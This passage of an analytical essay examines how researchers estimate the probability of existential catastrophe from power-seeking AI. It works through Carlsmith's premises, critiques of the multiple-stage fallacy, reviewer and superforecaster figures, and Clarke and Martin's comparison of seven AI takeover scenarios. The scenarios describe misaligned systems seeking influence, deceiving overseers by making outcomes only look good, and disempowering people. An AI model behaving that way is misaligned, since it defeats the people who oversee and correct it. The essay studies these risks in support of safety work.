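The two 40% figures lower the estimate most. On premise 3, Carlsmith expected fully aligned systems to be hard to build, but developers may only need systems that won't seek power in the situations those systems actually meet. He also expected testing to expose many of the systems that would seek power, unless they hid their intentions. On premise 5, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far less than humans losing control. A bad enough scare might lead governments to ban whole classes of system.

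In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. He had reported that his original central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood, and that low and high guesses for the premises gave results from 0.1% to 40%.

### Which multipolar premises the estimate leaves open

Carlsmith's premises are compatible with many owners and a slow takeoff. Premises 4 and 5 are about the total damage from all systems, so a thousand systems owned by different companies could satisfy them just as a single system could. He thinks AI could gain power in roughly similar ways whether one system dominates or many compete. None of the six premises requires a fast takeoff, though one would make premise 5 more likely by giving people less time to correct mistakes.

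The argument does require independent goals in the first sense, because the systems have to seek power their owners didn't intend them to have. The systems may agree or disagree with one another. Weak regulation isn't a separate premise, but premises 3, 4 and 5 are all more likely if governments respond badly to early accidents. Multiplying the 5% by the probability of weak regulation would therefore count it twice.

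The multipolar part of the estimate is the 5% multiplied by the probability of many owners *given* that this kind of catastrophe happens, not by the overall probability of many owners. If that conditional probability were 0.6, the multipolar part would be about 3%. That figure would still leave out most stories in which AI systems obey their owners, because Carlsmith excludes disasters where AI gives power to the wrong people.

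### How Carlsmith defends the long list

Carlsmith acknowledges all three dangers Yudkowsky described, but replies that using fewer premises can hide how many things an argument requires. As a check, he added a three-premise version. Its premises are that such systems become possible (65%), that aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive (35%), and that the misaligned ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is again about 5%.

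The agreement between the two versions is weak evidence that the long list did no harm, because Carlsmith deliberately tried to make them consistent. Any future that satisfies all six premises also satisfies the three, so the short version should give at least as high a probability. Before rounding, however, it gives 4.6%, compared with 5.1% for the long one. The difference is trivial for numbers this rough, but the fallacy would have made the long version's probability the lower of the two.

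He also calls the estimate a lower bound, because such a catastrophe could happen even if a premise is false. For example, someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity when there was little money in it. He would add a percentage point or two for such routes. In the forum discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he said he didn't think they made up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, the total would be about 10%.

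In *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), forum user AronT examines the estimate and agrees that these other routes are fairly unlikely, but makes an exception for premise 3. People might lose control to a large network of individually aligned AI systems because the network as a whole behaves like an agent with its own aims. This resembles Critch's Production Web, so the lower bound is probably least complete for the multipolar stories.

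### Soares's 77% and 69%

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, gave the three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He then gave the six premises 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He thought both results were somewhat too low, partly because some catastrophes wouldn't satisfy the premises and partly because he suspected he had committed the fallacy.

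His own numbers are good evidence for that suspicion, since the longer list seems to have lowered his answer even though he was watching for the problem. He gave the alignment premise 95% in the short version and 90% in the long one, where it also assumes strong incentives to build the systems. But he had given those incentives 100%, so assuming them should have made no difference. Splitting the last premise into parts also lowered its probability from 95% to about 90%.

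The longer list, though, lowered Soares's answer by only about a tenth. His 77% is 17 times Carlsmith's figure for the same three premises, so the length of the list can't explain most of their disagreement. Their estimates differ by a factor of 1.3 on when the technology will arrive, 2.7 on how difficult alignment is, and almost 5 on how likely misaligned systems are to cause a catastrophe.

That last factor depends largely on what people would do after a serious but survivable accident. Soares called the coronavirus pandemic a ten-trillion-dollar warning and predicted that governments still wouldn't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. He expected AI, with large companies behind it, to be even harder to restrain. Carlsmith found the comparison fairly compelling but noted that the public had reacted strongly to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He expected research bans, and perhaps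 threats to bomb large computing centres, if a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it.

Soares agreed that such a disaster might change minds, but he doubted that it would come first, because he thought few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everybody. This is a substantive reason to think that premise 5 is more likely if premise 4 is true, and Carlsmith replied that he had been considering a change to premise 5 for this reason. Raising its probability from 40% to 80% would double his estimate to about 10%. Soares has the better argument about how the two premises combine if he is right that capabilities will jump past the range where a disaster is survivable. Carlsmith expected years of work with gradually improving systems, which would leave more opportunity for a warning.

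### The pull towards 1 in 2ⁿ

Soares's main complaint about method is that if people try to sound reasonably uncertain by giving each of n premises a probability of about 50%, the product is about 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the premises are about. Three premises give 12.5% and six give about 1.6%. Soares noticed that Carlsmith's 5% falls between these, close to their geometric mean of 4.4%, and worried that it came mostly from the form of the argument.

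The coincidence proves little, because Carlsmith's six figures range from 40% to 95% and he gave reasons for each. In the short version, his figures for the last two premises are 35% and 20%, well below the noncommittal 50% that would produce 12.5%. He told Soares that he was more hopeful about many separate things, including the speed of takeoff and people's ability to correct mistakes, so he had serious doubts about several premises that Soares put above 90%.

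Soares makes a stronger case about another of Carlsmith's checks, which restated the premises in positive form, as a list of ways things might turn out fine. People avoid this particular catastrophe if at least one premise is false, so the positive form is a disjunction. If there are n ways to avoid it, and each has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is 87.5% for three ways and about 98.4% for six.

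Carlsmith's positive version gave a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe, but this is the original 5% subtracted from 100%, so it can't show whether the 5% was too low. Carlsmith agreed that he had meant the positive version for a different problem, which is that people may think it virtuous to be sceptical and so give a low probability to whatever claim they are shown.

### Survival as a conjunction

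Soares's remedy is to write an argument in which *survival* requires several things, and then try to reconcile it with the argument in which catastrophe does. In his example, humanity survives to 2070 only if all three of these conditions hold:

- There are at least 20 years to prepare (50%).
- The technical problem of alignment is pretty easy (75%).
- AI researchers take alignment seriously and handle it competently (60%).

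The product is 22.5%, which leaves a 77.5% chance of disaster. Soares didn't endorse these numbers. He chose them to show that someone who tries to be modest about every step can put the chance of disaster near 5% or 77.5%, depending on which outcome the steps lead to.

Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but objected that survival doesn't strictly need all three conditions. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and researchers who weren't especially competent might still solve an easy version of the problem. He thought the answer would depend mainly on whether the conditions are necessary, and that no one should be 100% confident that they are.

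Suppose survival is certain when all three conditions hold and has probability s when at least one fails. The total chance of survival is then 0.225 + 0.775 × s. This gives Soares's 22.5% if s is zero, and 61% if s is 0.5. To reach 95%, s would have to be about 0.94, so somebody who accepts both the three figures and Carlsmith's 5% has to believe that people would nearly always survive even when at least one condition fails.

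Carlsmith is therefore right that the 22.5% doesn't follow from the three figures alone. But Soares's exercise exposes an assumption that is hard to see in the six premises, namely that people have many ways to muddle through.

A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* raised a similar worry without arithmetic. A 5% chance of disaster means about 95% confidence that there won't be one, which seemed high to the commenter for a technology nobody has built yet. The commenter admitted that high confidence can be reasonable, as when an urn contains balls of seventeen colours and you are fairly sure that the next one won't be magenta. The right level of confidence therefore depends partly on whether catastrophe or survival is the single outcome among many.

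Eli Lifland raised a related point that matters for worlds with many owners. His review appears in Carlsmith (2021), *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, a collection by philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers. Lifland argued that people should ask how humanity could reach a position where *no* developer will ever deploy a system that causes a catastrophe. He thought that focusing on how to avoid a catastrophe leads them to ask instead whether a particular system will cause one. Suppose there are 20 developers, and each has a 95% chance of never deploying such a system. If they act independently, the chance that none of them ever does is 36%.

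Carlsmith agreed that his report could have emphasised this more, but thought that estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too many other problems, such as deliberate misuse. Lifland's argument is stronger for multipolar stories, because he needs only the chance of reaching a stable position, which is a much narrower question than the chance of a good future. However, the 36% is an upper limit on the chance of safety only if one deployment is enough for disaster. If other developers' systems could contain a rogue one, the chance of safety would be higher.

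### Soares's longer list of things that must go right

Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, developed the conjunctive account of survival into what he called a toy model. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human-level ability across the board.) He put the chance of ruin above 90% within our lifetimes. The model lists sixteen conditions in three groups:

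- *The state of the world.* Some way of using AGI to prevent a disaster has to exist, a leading organisation has to accept it, and governments mustn't get in the way. The organisation also needs time, so either it has no rival for several years or all its rivals are very cautious.
- *The technical work.* Researchers have to see every lethal problem far enough ahead to solve it. They have to do much of this before there is an AGI to study, unless the world can hold off deploying a misaligned one.
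- *The organisation itself.* Its managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and its staff have to avoid leaking the technology or leaving to found competitors.

This list has the same weakness that Soares found in Carlsmith's. Even if each condition had a probability of 0.9 given the earlier ones, the probability of survival would be only 0.19. At 0.5 each, it would be about 1 in 65,000. A reader could fairly accuse Soares of making survival look hopeless by adding conditions.

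Soares anticipated the accusation and accepted that the conditions are correlated, mainly because they all depend on how competent humanity is. The chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of their separate probabilities. He wrote that his estimate of survival couldn't fall below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's competence, however many conditions he listed. Given how the US government had handled the pandemic, he didn't think that chance was large.

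Suppose, with made-up numbers, that humanity has a 10% chance of proving competent. If it does, each of the sixteen conditions has a probability of 0.95, and if it doesn't, each has a probability of 0.5. Survival, which requires all sixteen, then has a probability of about 4.4%, nearly all of it from futures in which humanity is competent. A forecaster who estimated each condition separately would give it a probability of 0.545, and multiplying sixteen of those gives about 0.006%, which is too low by a factor of roughly 700. With a list this long, the estimate depends almost entirely on humanity's competence, the common cause, so a forecaster would do better to argue about that than about the sixteen conditions.

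Soares also conceded that some conditions can substitute for others. A very good technical solution, for example, might make it unnecessary for rival companies or governments to coordinate. Carlsmith had made the same objection to the shorter list, and it raises the chance of survival further. One reader complained that the model assumes an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, which is a large premise to leave out. Another replied that human intelligence is easy to surpass, since a program that had trained for about three days surpassed 2,500 years of human thinking about the game Go. But Go has fixed rules and can be replayed any number of times, so this example shows only that machines *can* overtake people quickly, and the missing premise still needs a probability.

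### Arguments that really are conjunctive

Carlsmith's general answer to Soares was that every argument has a "true conjunctiveness", which a good breakdown shows in full without exaggerating it. His example of a truly conjunctive claim is that next New Year's Day, shortly after winning the lottery, you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Multiplying probabilities is the right way to estimate how likely that is. An overly specific forecast about a technology's development can be conjunctive in the same way, though less obviously.

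Carlsmith thought the AI argument had at least two separate stages, because AI has to arrive and then everyone has to die as a result. He thought three stages seemed close to the minimum: AI arrives by 2070, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it. Reasonable people can doubt any one of these without doubting the others, so he didn't accept that he had stretched the argument to make the probability smaller.

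This is convincing for three premises and less so for six. Premise 4 is an early stage of premise 5, since AI could hardly take power from all of humanity without doing a trillion dollars of damage. Separating them is still useful, because people might stop the process in between, but it also adds another premise that might get a cautious 65%. Soares accepted that some arguments are conjunctive and some disjunctive, but he thought Carlsmith had treated survival as disjunctive when a conjunctive account was more appropriate. He thought this would make the estimated chance of survival too high unless Carlsmith was very good at giving extreme probabilities.

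If a hidden factor links several premises, Carlsmith advises making it a premise of its own. In Silver's forecast, that factor might have been that Trump was a very effective campaigner, though a forecaster would also have to count the futures in which he was a poor campaigner and won anyway.

The same procedure works for AI. Suppose there is a 50% chance that institutions handle AI badly. Alignment failure, uncorrected early accidents and loss of human control each have a probability of 0.8 if institutions handle AI badly and 0.2 if they handle it well, and are otherwise independent. Each has an overall probability of 0.5, so multiplying the three gives 1 in 8, as in Soares's argument about cautious forecasters. The correct answer is 0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³, or 0.26. Accounting for the common cause roughly doubles the estimate, even though the probability of each premise is still 0.5.

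Carlsmith has the better argument, because his advice removes the error while keeping the reasons for each premise visible. Soares's point still matters in practice, since the report's six premises don't include a common cause. Carlsmith said he hoped to try versions based on factors such as takeoff speed and civilisational competence.

### Correlation in the world and in one person's outlook

While looking for common causes, Carlsmith noticed that some correlations come instead from how one outcome changes our trust in a forecaster. The difficulty of alignment is a technical matter and seems to have little to do with how well governments respond, but Yudkowsky has made pessimistic predictions about both. If alignment proves as hard as he expected, that is a reason to trust his other predictions more, including the one about governments. Carlsmith called such correlations "epistemically-flavored".

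For a single forecast, a correlation in the forecaster's outlook matters as much as one in the world, because a conditional probability should reflect everything the forecaster would learn if the condition were true. The difference matters when people decide what to do. If competent governments really make alignment easier to solve, improving governments also helps with alignment, but it doesn't if the two are linked only because one pessimist expected both to go badly.

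The reviews that Carlsmith collected show how strongly outlooks differ. The table gives the answers of ten reviewers on two of the six premises, along with their overall estimates:

| Reviewer | Alignment difficulty (premise 3) | Disempowerment (premise 5) | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 15% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 40% | 20% | 0.5% |
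| David Wallace | 30% | 75% | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 80% | 90% | 2% |
| Christian Tarsney | 50% | 50% | 3.5% |
| Neel Nanda | 70% | 64% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 65% | 50% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 75% | 80% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 75% | 95% | 65% |

The three reviewers who gave alignment difficulty at least 75% all gave disempowerment at least 80%. Using six premises also didn't commit any reviewer to a low overall estimate. Kokotajlo, who shared the worry about the multiple-stage fallacy, gave six figures that multiply to 44% but an overall estimate of 65%.

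To test this pattern, AronT converted the reviewers' probabilities to log-odds, which spread out values near 0% and 100%, and calculated a correlation for each of the 15 pairs of premises. AronT left out one anonymous reviewer and split Soares's combined answers among the separate premises. In a simple test, more of the correlations were positive than chance would explain. AronT suggested that people who believe in sudden jumps would expect both difficult alignment and a rapid takeover, while people who believe incentives are powerful would give premises 2 and 4 higher probabilities.

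AronT advised putting almost no trust in the test, because it wrongly treats the 15 correlations as independent. Even a better test on these data would compare different people, while the multiple-stage fallacy is a mistake that one person makes. If pessimists and optimists each gave perfect conditional probabilities, their answers would still form this pattern. So the analysis supports the idea that general outlooks shape all the answers, but it doesn't show that any reviewer's product was too low.

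AronT's other argument does apply to one person. People usually estimate AI risk because somebody else has already claimed that it is high. If the first three premises come true, the person who expected them has been right three times, and the doubter should trust that person more about the fourth, even without understanding why. AronT compared the doubter to a trader who loses money betting against the market on three unrelated companies and hesitates before trying a fourth. This is a good reason to raise the probabilities of the later premises, though it is weaker if most people expected the first few anyway. For example, Soares and Carlsmith both gave premise 2 at least 80%, so if it came true, that would be little reason to trust one of them over the other.

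AronT also cited a theorem that idealised reasoners come to trust any simple procedure whose statements keep proving correct. The theorem describes what happens as the number of statements grows without limit, so it provides little guidance about a list of six premises.

Nine of the reviewers gave a figure for every premise. Averaging their answers to each premise and then multiplying the six averages gives 5.6%, while multiplying each reviewer's own six answers and then averaging the nine results gives 11.2%. The higher figure is appropriate for a reader who considers each reviewer equally likely to be right. For that reader the premises are correlated, even if no reviewer thought they were, and the first method loses this correlation by mixing one reviewer's optimism about alignment with another's pessimism about governments.

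A similar gap appeared when the forecasting company Good Judgment put the six premises to superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) reports median answers of 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. These multiply to about 0.2%, but the group's median estimate of the overall risk was 1%. Part of the gap may come from using medians, since the median of several products needn't equal the product of the medians. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and far less worried about the last three. He lowered his own estimate only somewhat, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and he considered premise 6 largely a question of ethics.

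## A five-stage estimate of 2.6% and Max Harms's reply

Yudkowsky and Soares later argued in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would kill everybody. The blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, reviewed the book and put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. He considers even that an outrageous risk. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that Adelstein had committed the multiple-stage fallacy in all three ways Yudkowsky had described.

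### Five ways to avoid catastrophe

Adelstein listed five things that could save humanity. In his account, a catastrophe requires all five to fail, so he puts its probability at 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. The last column below follows from his figures.

| What prevents the catastrophe | Chance that it works, if nothing earlier has | Share of all futures |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents. | 10% | 10% |
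| Ordinary training produces aligned AI. | 70% | 63% |
| Researchers find better alignment methods in time. | 70% | 18.9% |
| AI causes a frightening near-miss and people shut it down. | 60% | 4.9% |
| Superintelligent AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity. | 20% | 0.6% |
| Nothing does. | | 2.6% |

Alignment succeeds in about 82% of these futures, so most of Adelstein's optimism is about alignment. Harms points out that the book calls for a ban, so futures that a ban saves don't count against the book. But those make up at most 15% of the total, so most of the disagreement remains.

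Adelstein knew about the fallacy and denied committing it. In a passage that Harms quotes, he wrote, "I'm explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages". He thought Silver's forecast was different because if Trump passed three stages, he would very probably pass the rest, whereas people might still stop a misaligned AI. He added that people also make the opposite mistake and forget to multiply.

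### Taking the outside view five times

Harms replied that calling a probability conditional doesn't make it conditional. He objected in particular to Adelstein's remark that taking "the outside view on each step" leaves considerable uncertainty about many of the steps. Taking the outside view means judging a case by how similar cases turn out, or by what other informed people think, without examining the details of the case itself.

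In Harms's example, a forecaster asks whether humanity will survive a hundred years of superintelligence. It has to survive 2026, then 2027 given that it survived 2026, and so on. The forecaster knows nothing in particular about 2093 and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving that year, which sounds reasonable. Using 99% for every year gives a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of surviving all hundred, so the forecaster concludes that AI has a 63% chance of killing everyone.

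Using 99% for every year ignores the evidence that decades of survival would give that the AI was safe. Suppose the AI is equally likely to be harmless or to have a 2% chance of killing everyone each year. The risk in the first year is 1%, as in Harms's example, but if people survive to the hundredth year, the risk that year is about 0.24%. The chance that the AI kills everyone within the century is 43%. The mistake makes catastrophe look too likely here because survival requires getting through every year. In Adelstein's list, catastrophe requires every stage, so the same mistake would make it look too unlikely.

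A forecaster who wants to give weight to the outside view can apply it once, to the final answer. Suppose someone's own arguments give each of five stages a 0.9 chance of going wrong, while outsiders would say 0.5. Averaging the two at every stage gives 0.7⁵, or 17%. Averaging the two final answers, 59% and 3%, gives 31%. The 17% figure is right only if the outsiders could be wrong about each stage independently. If they are either sensible or too complacent about AI in general, 31% is the better estimate.

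Robins (2026) used the second method in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*. He worked through a list of claims that would each prevent catastrophe if true, and reached 42.22%. He then averaged this with the superforecasters' median of 0.88%, giving the superforecasters 60% of the weight, and got 17.42%. A year earlier his total was 3.38%, although his staged estimate was already 37.5%. Most of the increase came from giving outsiders' estimates less weight, and his changes to the stages contributed far less.

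It isn't clear how much Adelstein repeated the same caution across the five stages. The chance of five coin flips all landing heads is 3.1%, close to his 2.6%, but his chances of failure range from 0.3 to 0.9, and he argued for each one. The arguments themselves are better evidence for Harms's point than that similarity is.

### What a failure of alignment would teach

Adelstein expects better alignment methods partly because AI can be steered through reinforcement learning and trained in many environments. Harms objects that we only reach this stage if such training has already failed, so the same reasons shouldn't count again. He suggests merging the two alignment stages into one with a 91% chance of success.

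Merging the two stages doesn't change the total, since 0.3 × 0.3 is 0.09. But it makes the claim easier to judge, because being 91% sure that people will align superintelligence in time sounds much bolder than being 70% sure at each of two stages. Someone who was only 80% sure would get a total of 5.8%.

The estimate is quite sensitive to these two figures:

| Change to Adelstein's chances of failure | Total |
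|---|---|
| None | 2.6% |
| Both alignment stages rise from 0.3 to 0.5. | 7.2% |
| Only the second alignment stage rises, from 0.3 to 0.6. | 5.2% |
| The second alignment stage rises to 0.6, shutdown from 0.4 to 0.6, and the last stage from 0.8 to 0.95. | 9.2% |

The 7.2% reflects a different opinion about how hard alignment is, including whether ordinary training will work. The 5.2% comes from keeping Adelstein's 70% for ordinary training but treating a failure there as evidence that alignment is hard, which makes better methods less likely to work too. This change in conditioning alone doubles the original 2.6%.

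The 9.2% figure comes from applying the same reasoning to the later stages. If misalignment has survived every method that researchers tried, it may be hard to detect, so a useful near-miss is less likely. Adelstein doubts that AI could win, partly because it might need to experiment in the open. Harms answers that by this stage nobody has raised an effective alarm, so visible experiments might not give the AI away.

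These updates might not go in Harms's direction. If ordinary training failed conspicuously, companies might spend far more on alternatives, and the 70% estimate for better methods could then be fair. Conditioning also can't explain the whole disagreement. To reach even a 50% chance of catastrophe, each of the last four stages would need about an 86% chance of failing, and moving from Adelstein's figures to those requires different beliefs about AI.

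Harms himself uses stages questionably when he disputes the 60% estimate for shutdown. He says the AI has to be scary, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each of these five conditions has an 80% chance, the chance of a shutdown is 33%, which would raise Adelstein's total to 4.4%. But people frightened enough to unite against an AI would probably also be more willing to keep it banned, so multiplying the five figures as if they were independent understates the chance of a shutdown.

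Scott Alexander considered a similar stage in *My AI Opinions* but declined to multiply by it. He gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems people can no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity, and a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before then. Multiplying 20% by the 60% chance of no pause gives 12%, but he keeps his estimate at about 20% because he thinks a pause would mostly postpone the danger. He also thinks pauses are more likely in worlds that were safer anyway, since long timelines and early warnings help with both pauses and alignment.

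The second reason matters even if a pause always works. Suppose half of all worlds are dangerous, with a 35% risk and a 20% chance of a pause, and the other half have a 5% risk and a 60% chance of a pause. The averages are still 20% and 40%, but the remaining risk is 15%, because pauses happen mostly in the worlds where the risk was already low.

### Replies to Harms

The commenter 1a3orn pointed out that Adelstein had probably used "RLHF" to mean present alignment methods in general. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is one such method, which trains AI to give answers people rate highly. Harms had spent much of his reply on its weaknesses, and he conceded that this part might not persuade. The concession weakens his case against the 70% for ordinary training but strengthens his complaint about double counting, because if that stage already includes every present method,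 fewer methods are left for the next.

Adelstein defended the estimate in a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, released as Doom Debates' *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026). Shapira, who puts the risk at 50%, raised the multiple-stage objection and remained unconvinced. He later commented that Harms had identified what was wrong with the stages in a way he hadn't managed during the debate.

Another commenter on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* argued that the case for catastrophe really is a conjunction, so any one of many things would prevent it. That is true of a single route to catastrophe, but avoiding catastrophe means avoiding every route, and something that blocks one may not block another.

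### Routes missing from the list

Harms names several routes that the five stages leave out. Someone could use an obedient superintelligence to commit an atrocity. One rogue system could hold humanity hostage with a devastating weapon even if nearly all the others were aligned. People could gradually lose influence to AI or give up much of their humanity to keep up with it, a possibility for which he recommends reading Christiano's *What failure looks like*. He adds that there are probably routes nobody has thought of.

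Adelstein did account for some of them separately, giving a probability of about 8% to people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. If that is the risk in futures that escape the misalignment catastrophe, his total is 0.026 + 0.974 × 0.08, or 10.4%. The 2.6% therefore covers only the misalignment catastrophe, and quoting it as his estimate of all AI risk understates his total by a factor of about four. Better conditioning wouldn't settle this part of the dispute, because it is about what the number covers.

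Alexander, too, assigns more risk to the routes outside his headline figure than to the one it covers. He puts a 20% chance on the first unstoppable AI systems eliminating humanity. If they don't, he sees a 30% chance that something else permanently ruins humanity's prospects, such as an abhorrent regime or a war on the way to superintelligence. That adds 0.8 × 0.3, or 24 percentage points, to his 20%.

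*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* keeps such routes visible by dividing existential outcomes into those that involve a specified catastrophe and those that don't, including gradual permanent disempowerment. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also adds routes together. Its formula is

P(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability of transformative AI and p₂ the probability that it takes over. The other two are the probabilities of separate ways a takeover could end badly, and the factor (1 − p₃) prevents double counting. But the formula treats every future without a takeover as benign. Unless "takeover" includes a gradual loss of control, the formula needs another term, p₁(1 − p₂)p₅, where p₅ is the chance of catastrophe without a takeover.

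### What this means for multipolar stories

We can learn very little about competitive erosion from a staged estimate for one kind of takeover, because futures that are safe from takeover may not be safe from erosion. Adelstein counts a future as safe once alignment works. In the gradual disempowerment argument, people can lose control even if every AI system obeys its owner, so those futures, which make up about 82% of his total, are still in danger. If people gradually lost control in just 5% of them, that would add 4.1 percentage points, more than the original 2.6%.

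Robins's estimate has a similar gap. He gives 25% to one claim on his list, that AI won't try to conquer the universe. That would prevent an ordinary takeover, but the companies in Critch's Production Web can ruin humanity without any such ambition. The superforecasters' 0.88% also covers only events that kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, so it excludes outcomes in which people survive but lose all their influence.

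Christiano's influence-seeking story begins with misaligned AI, so it passes through Adelstein's first three stages. Adding it to the 2.6% as a completely new route would therefore count some futures twice. Adelstein's 60% chance that shutdown works fits this story badly, because in it people fix the small failures and come to depend on the systems that remain. Suppose half of the futures with misaligned AI are like this, and shutdown works in only 30% of them. The total then rises from 2.6% to 3.6%.

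Having many owners also makes the alignment stages harder to pass. Harms notes that a solution has to be applied to every AI that matters, and that companies in a race may skip it if it reduces performance. One careless company may be enough for the stage to fail, as in Lifland's example of 20 developers.

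## Which premises do seven takeover scenarios need?

Carlsmith's and Adelstein's estimates each cover many possible stories at once, so they can't show which premises a particular story needs. In 2021 the researchers Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin compared seven stories of AI takeover, by which they meant that AI systems with goals people wouldn't want end up making the most important decisions about the future. Four of the seven are Parts I and II of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, his *Another (outer) alignment failure story* and Critch's Production Web. The other three are:

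- *Brain in a box.* One AI system rapidly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's and takes over.
- *Flash economy.* In this fastest version of Critch's story, several systems become superintelligent within months.
- *Soft takeoff with one winner.* In Daniel Kokotajlo's story, AI improves without a sudden jump and spreads through the economy, until one system pulls far enough ahead to defeat everyone else.

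Clarke and Martin sorted the stories by whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, whether one system takes over or many do, and how the systems' goals go wrong. Training can reward the wrong goal (outer misalignment) or produce a different goal from the one it rewards (inner misalignment).

The comparison counts AI systems, not owners, so a story could qualify as multipolar even if one company owned every system in it. Its definition of takeover also leaves out futures where people lose control even though every AI system obeys. The comparison therefore can't show whether catastrophe in general requires AI systems with independent goals.

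### Why nobody stops it

The brain-in-a-box story assumes that AI improves too fast for anyone to respond. In the slower stories, people have years to respond, so those stories need a reason why people don't use that time. In a follow-up, Martin, with Clarke's help, compared the stories on four more characteristics.

*Crucial decisions* are the specific choices people have to get wrong. A story that needs many of them is less plausible than one that ends the same way whatever people choose. Kokotajlo's story needs a government or research group to concentrate enough resources to gain a strong lead. Part I of *What failure looks like* needs few identifiable decisions, because people only have to keep automating.

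*Competitive pressure* is the strength of the incentives to keep deploying AI despite the danger. Richard Ngo expects a slow catastrophe to produce unprecedented support for stopping it. Carlsmith is less hopeful, noting that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to agree about climate change by the 1980s, yet the problem kept growing. The follow-up suggests that the comparison with climate change fits best if profits arrive long before the damage and the damage mostly harms other people.

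*Takeover capabilities* are the abilities AI needs to win. A brain in a box starts without power and has to defeat everyone. In Part I, AI needs no such ability because people hand over control, and in most of the other stories it already runs factories or drones when the conflict begins. Nobody knows how large an advantage would be enough. The follow-up mentions that Hitler had almost no resources in 1920 but controlled a significant share of the world's resources twenty years later. But he got them by taking over an existing state, and then lost to a coalition, so the example is better evidence that power can grow quickly than that one party can defeat everybody.

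The last characteristic is *hackability*, Clarke and Martin's term for how far people can fix misbehaving AI with small corrections. If corrections always work, people are safe, and if they never work, early accidents may frighten people into slowing down. The most dangerous case is when corrections work until AI becomes too capable for them.

A slow story needs corrections to work for a while and then fail, so it doesn't simply become more likely as alignment gets harder. Suppose the probability is 0.3 that corrections always work, 0.5 that they work only for a while, and 0.2 that they never work. The premise "alignment is hard" would get 0.7 because it includes the case where corrections never work, but the premise that the slow story needs should get only 0.5.

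The two posts disagree in places. The first says that *Another (outer) alignment failure story* needs somewhat stronger competition than Part I, because people see more accidents and carry on anyway. The follow-up says the story assumes weaker competition, because its characters try so hard to fix things. The first post is about how much competition would make the story believable, while the follow-up is about how much competition the story describes.

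### The seven stories and the four premises

Clarke and Martin didn't rate the four premises, but their descriptions of the scenarios give enough detail to rate each one. In the table, a premise is required if the story can't happen without it, and helpful if it only makes the story more likely. An AI has independent goals if its goals differ from its owners'. Weak regulation is required if the story can happen only when authorities keep failing while they still have time to act.

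| Story | Many owners | Independent goals | Weak regulation | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Unnecessary. One developer is enough. | Required. | Helpful. Rules might prevent the launch, but afterwards there is no time to react. | Unnecessary. AI improves in a sudden jump. |
| Flash economy | Required. The breakthrough has to leak or be shared. | Required. | Helpful. Events move too fast for people to coordinate. | Unnecessary. The jump takes months. |
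| *What failure looks like*, Part I | Helpful. Competition encourages automation. | Required. AI pursues measurable stand-ins for what people want. | Required. Nobody restricts heavy automation. | Required. People hand over control gradually. |
| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | Helpful. Rivalry between two states is enough. | Required. AI makes the world look good instead of making it good. | Required. Authorities fix each failure but never change course. | Required. The fixes work for years. |
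| Production Web | Required. Automated companies compete and trade with each other. | Required, although Critch blames failed coordination more. | Required. Companies capture their regulators. | Unnecessary. The flash economy is a faster version. |
| *What failure looks like*, Part II | Helpful. Competition explains why people keep deploying AI after accidents. | Required. AI seeks influence. | Required. Authorities respond badly to worsening disasters. | Required. Institutions need time to become dependent. |
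| Soft takeoff with one winner | Helpful. Rivalry motivates the leader. | Required, but only in the winning system. | Helpful. A government may run the winning project. | Required. AI spreads widely before one system pulls ahead. |

None of the seven stories requires all four premises. Four require weak regulation, four require a slow takeoff, and only two require many owners. Multiplying the probabilities of all four premises would therefore leave out some of the futures in which each story happens.

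All seven scenarios require independent goals, but this follows from how Clarke and Martin defined takeover. The follow-up adds a story, Automated War, that almost works without independent goals. Countries give control of their armies to AI systems that represent their operators' goals well. But the systems misjudge one another and their chances of winning, and have committed themselves to wars that turn out to be ruinous. Even here, people can't simply order the systems to stand down, so alignment has partly failed.

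### When a slow takeoff has one winner

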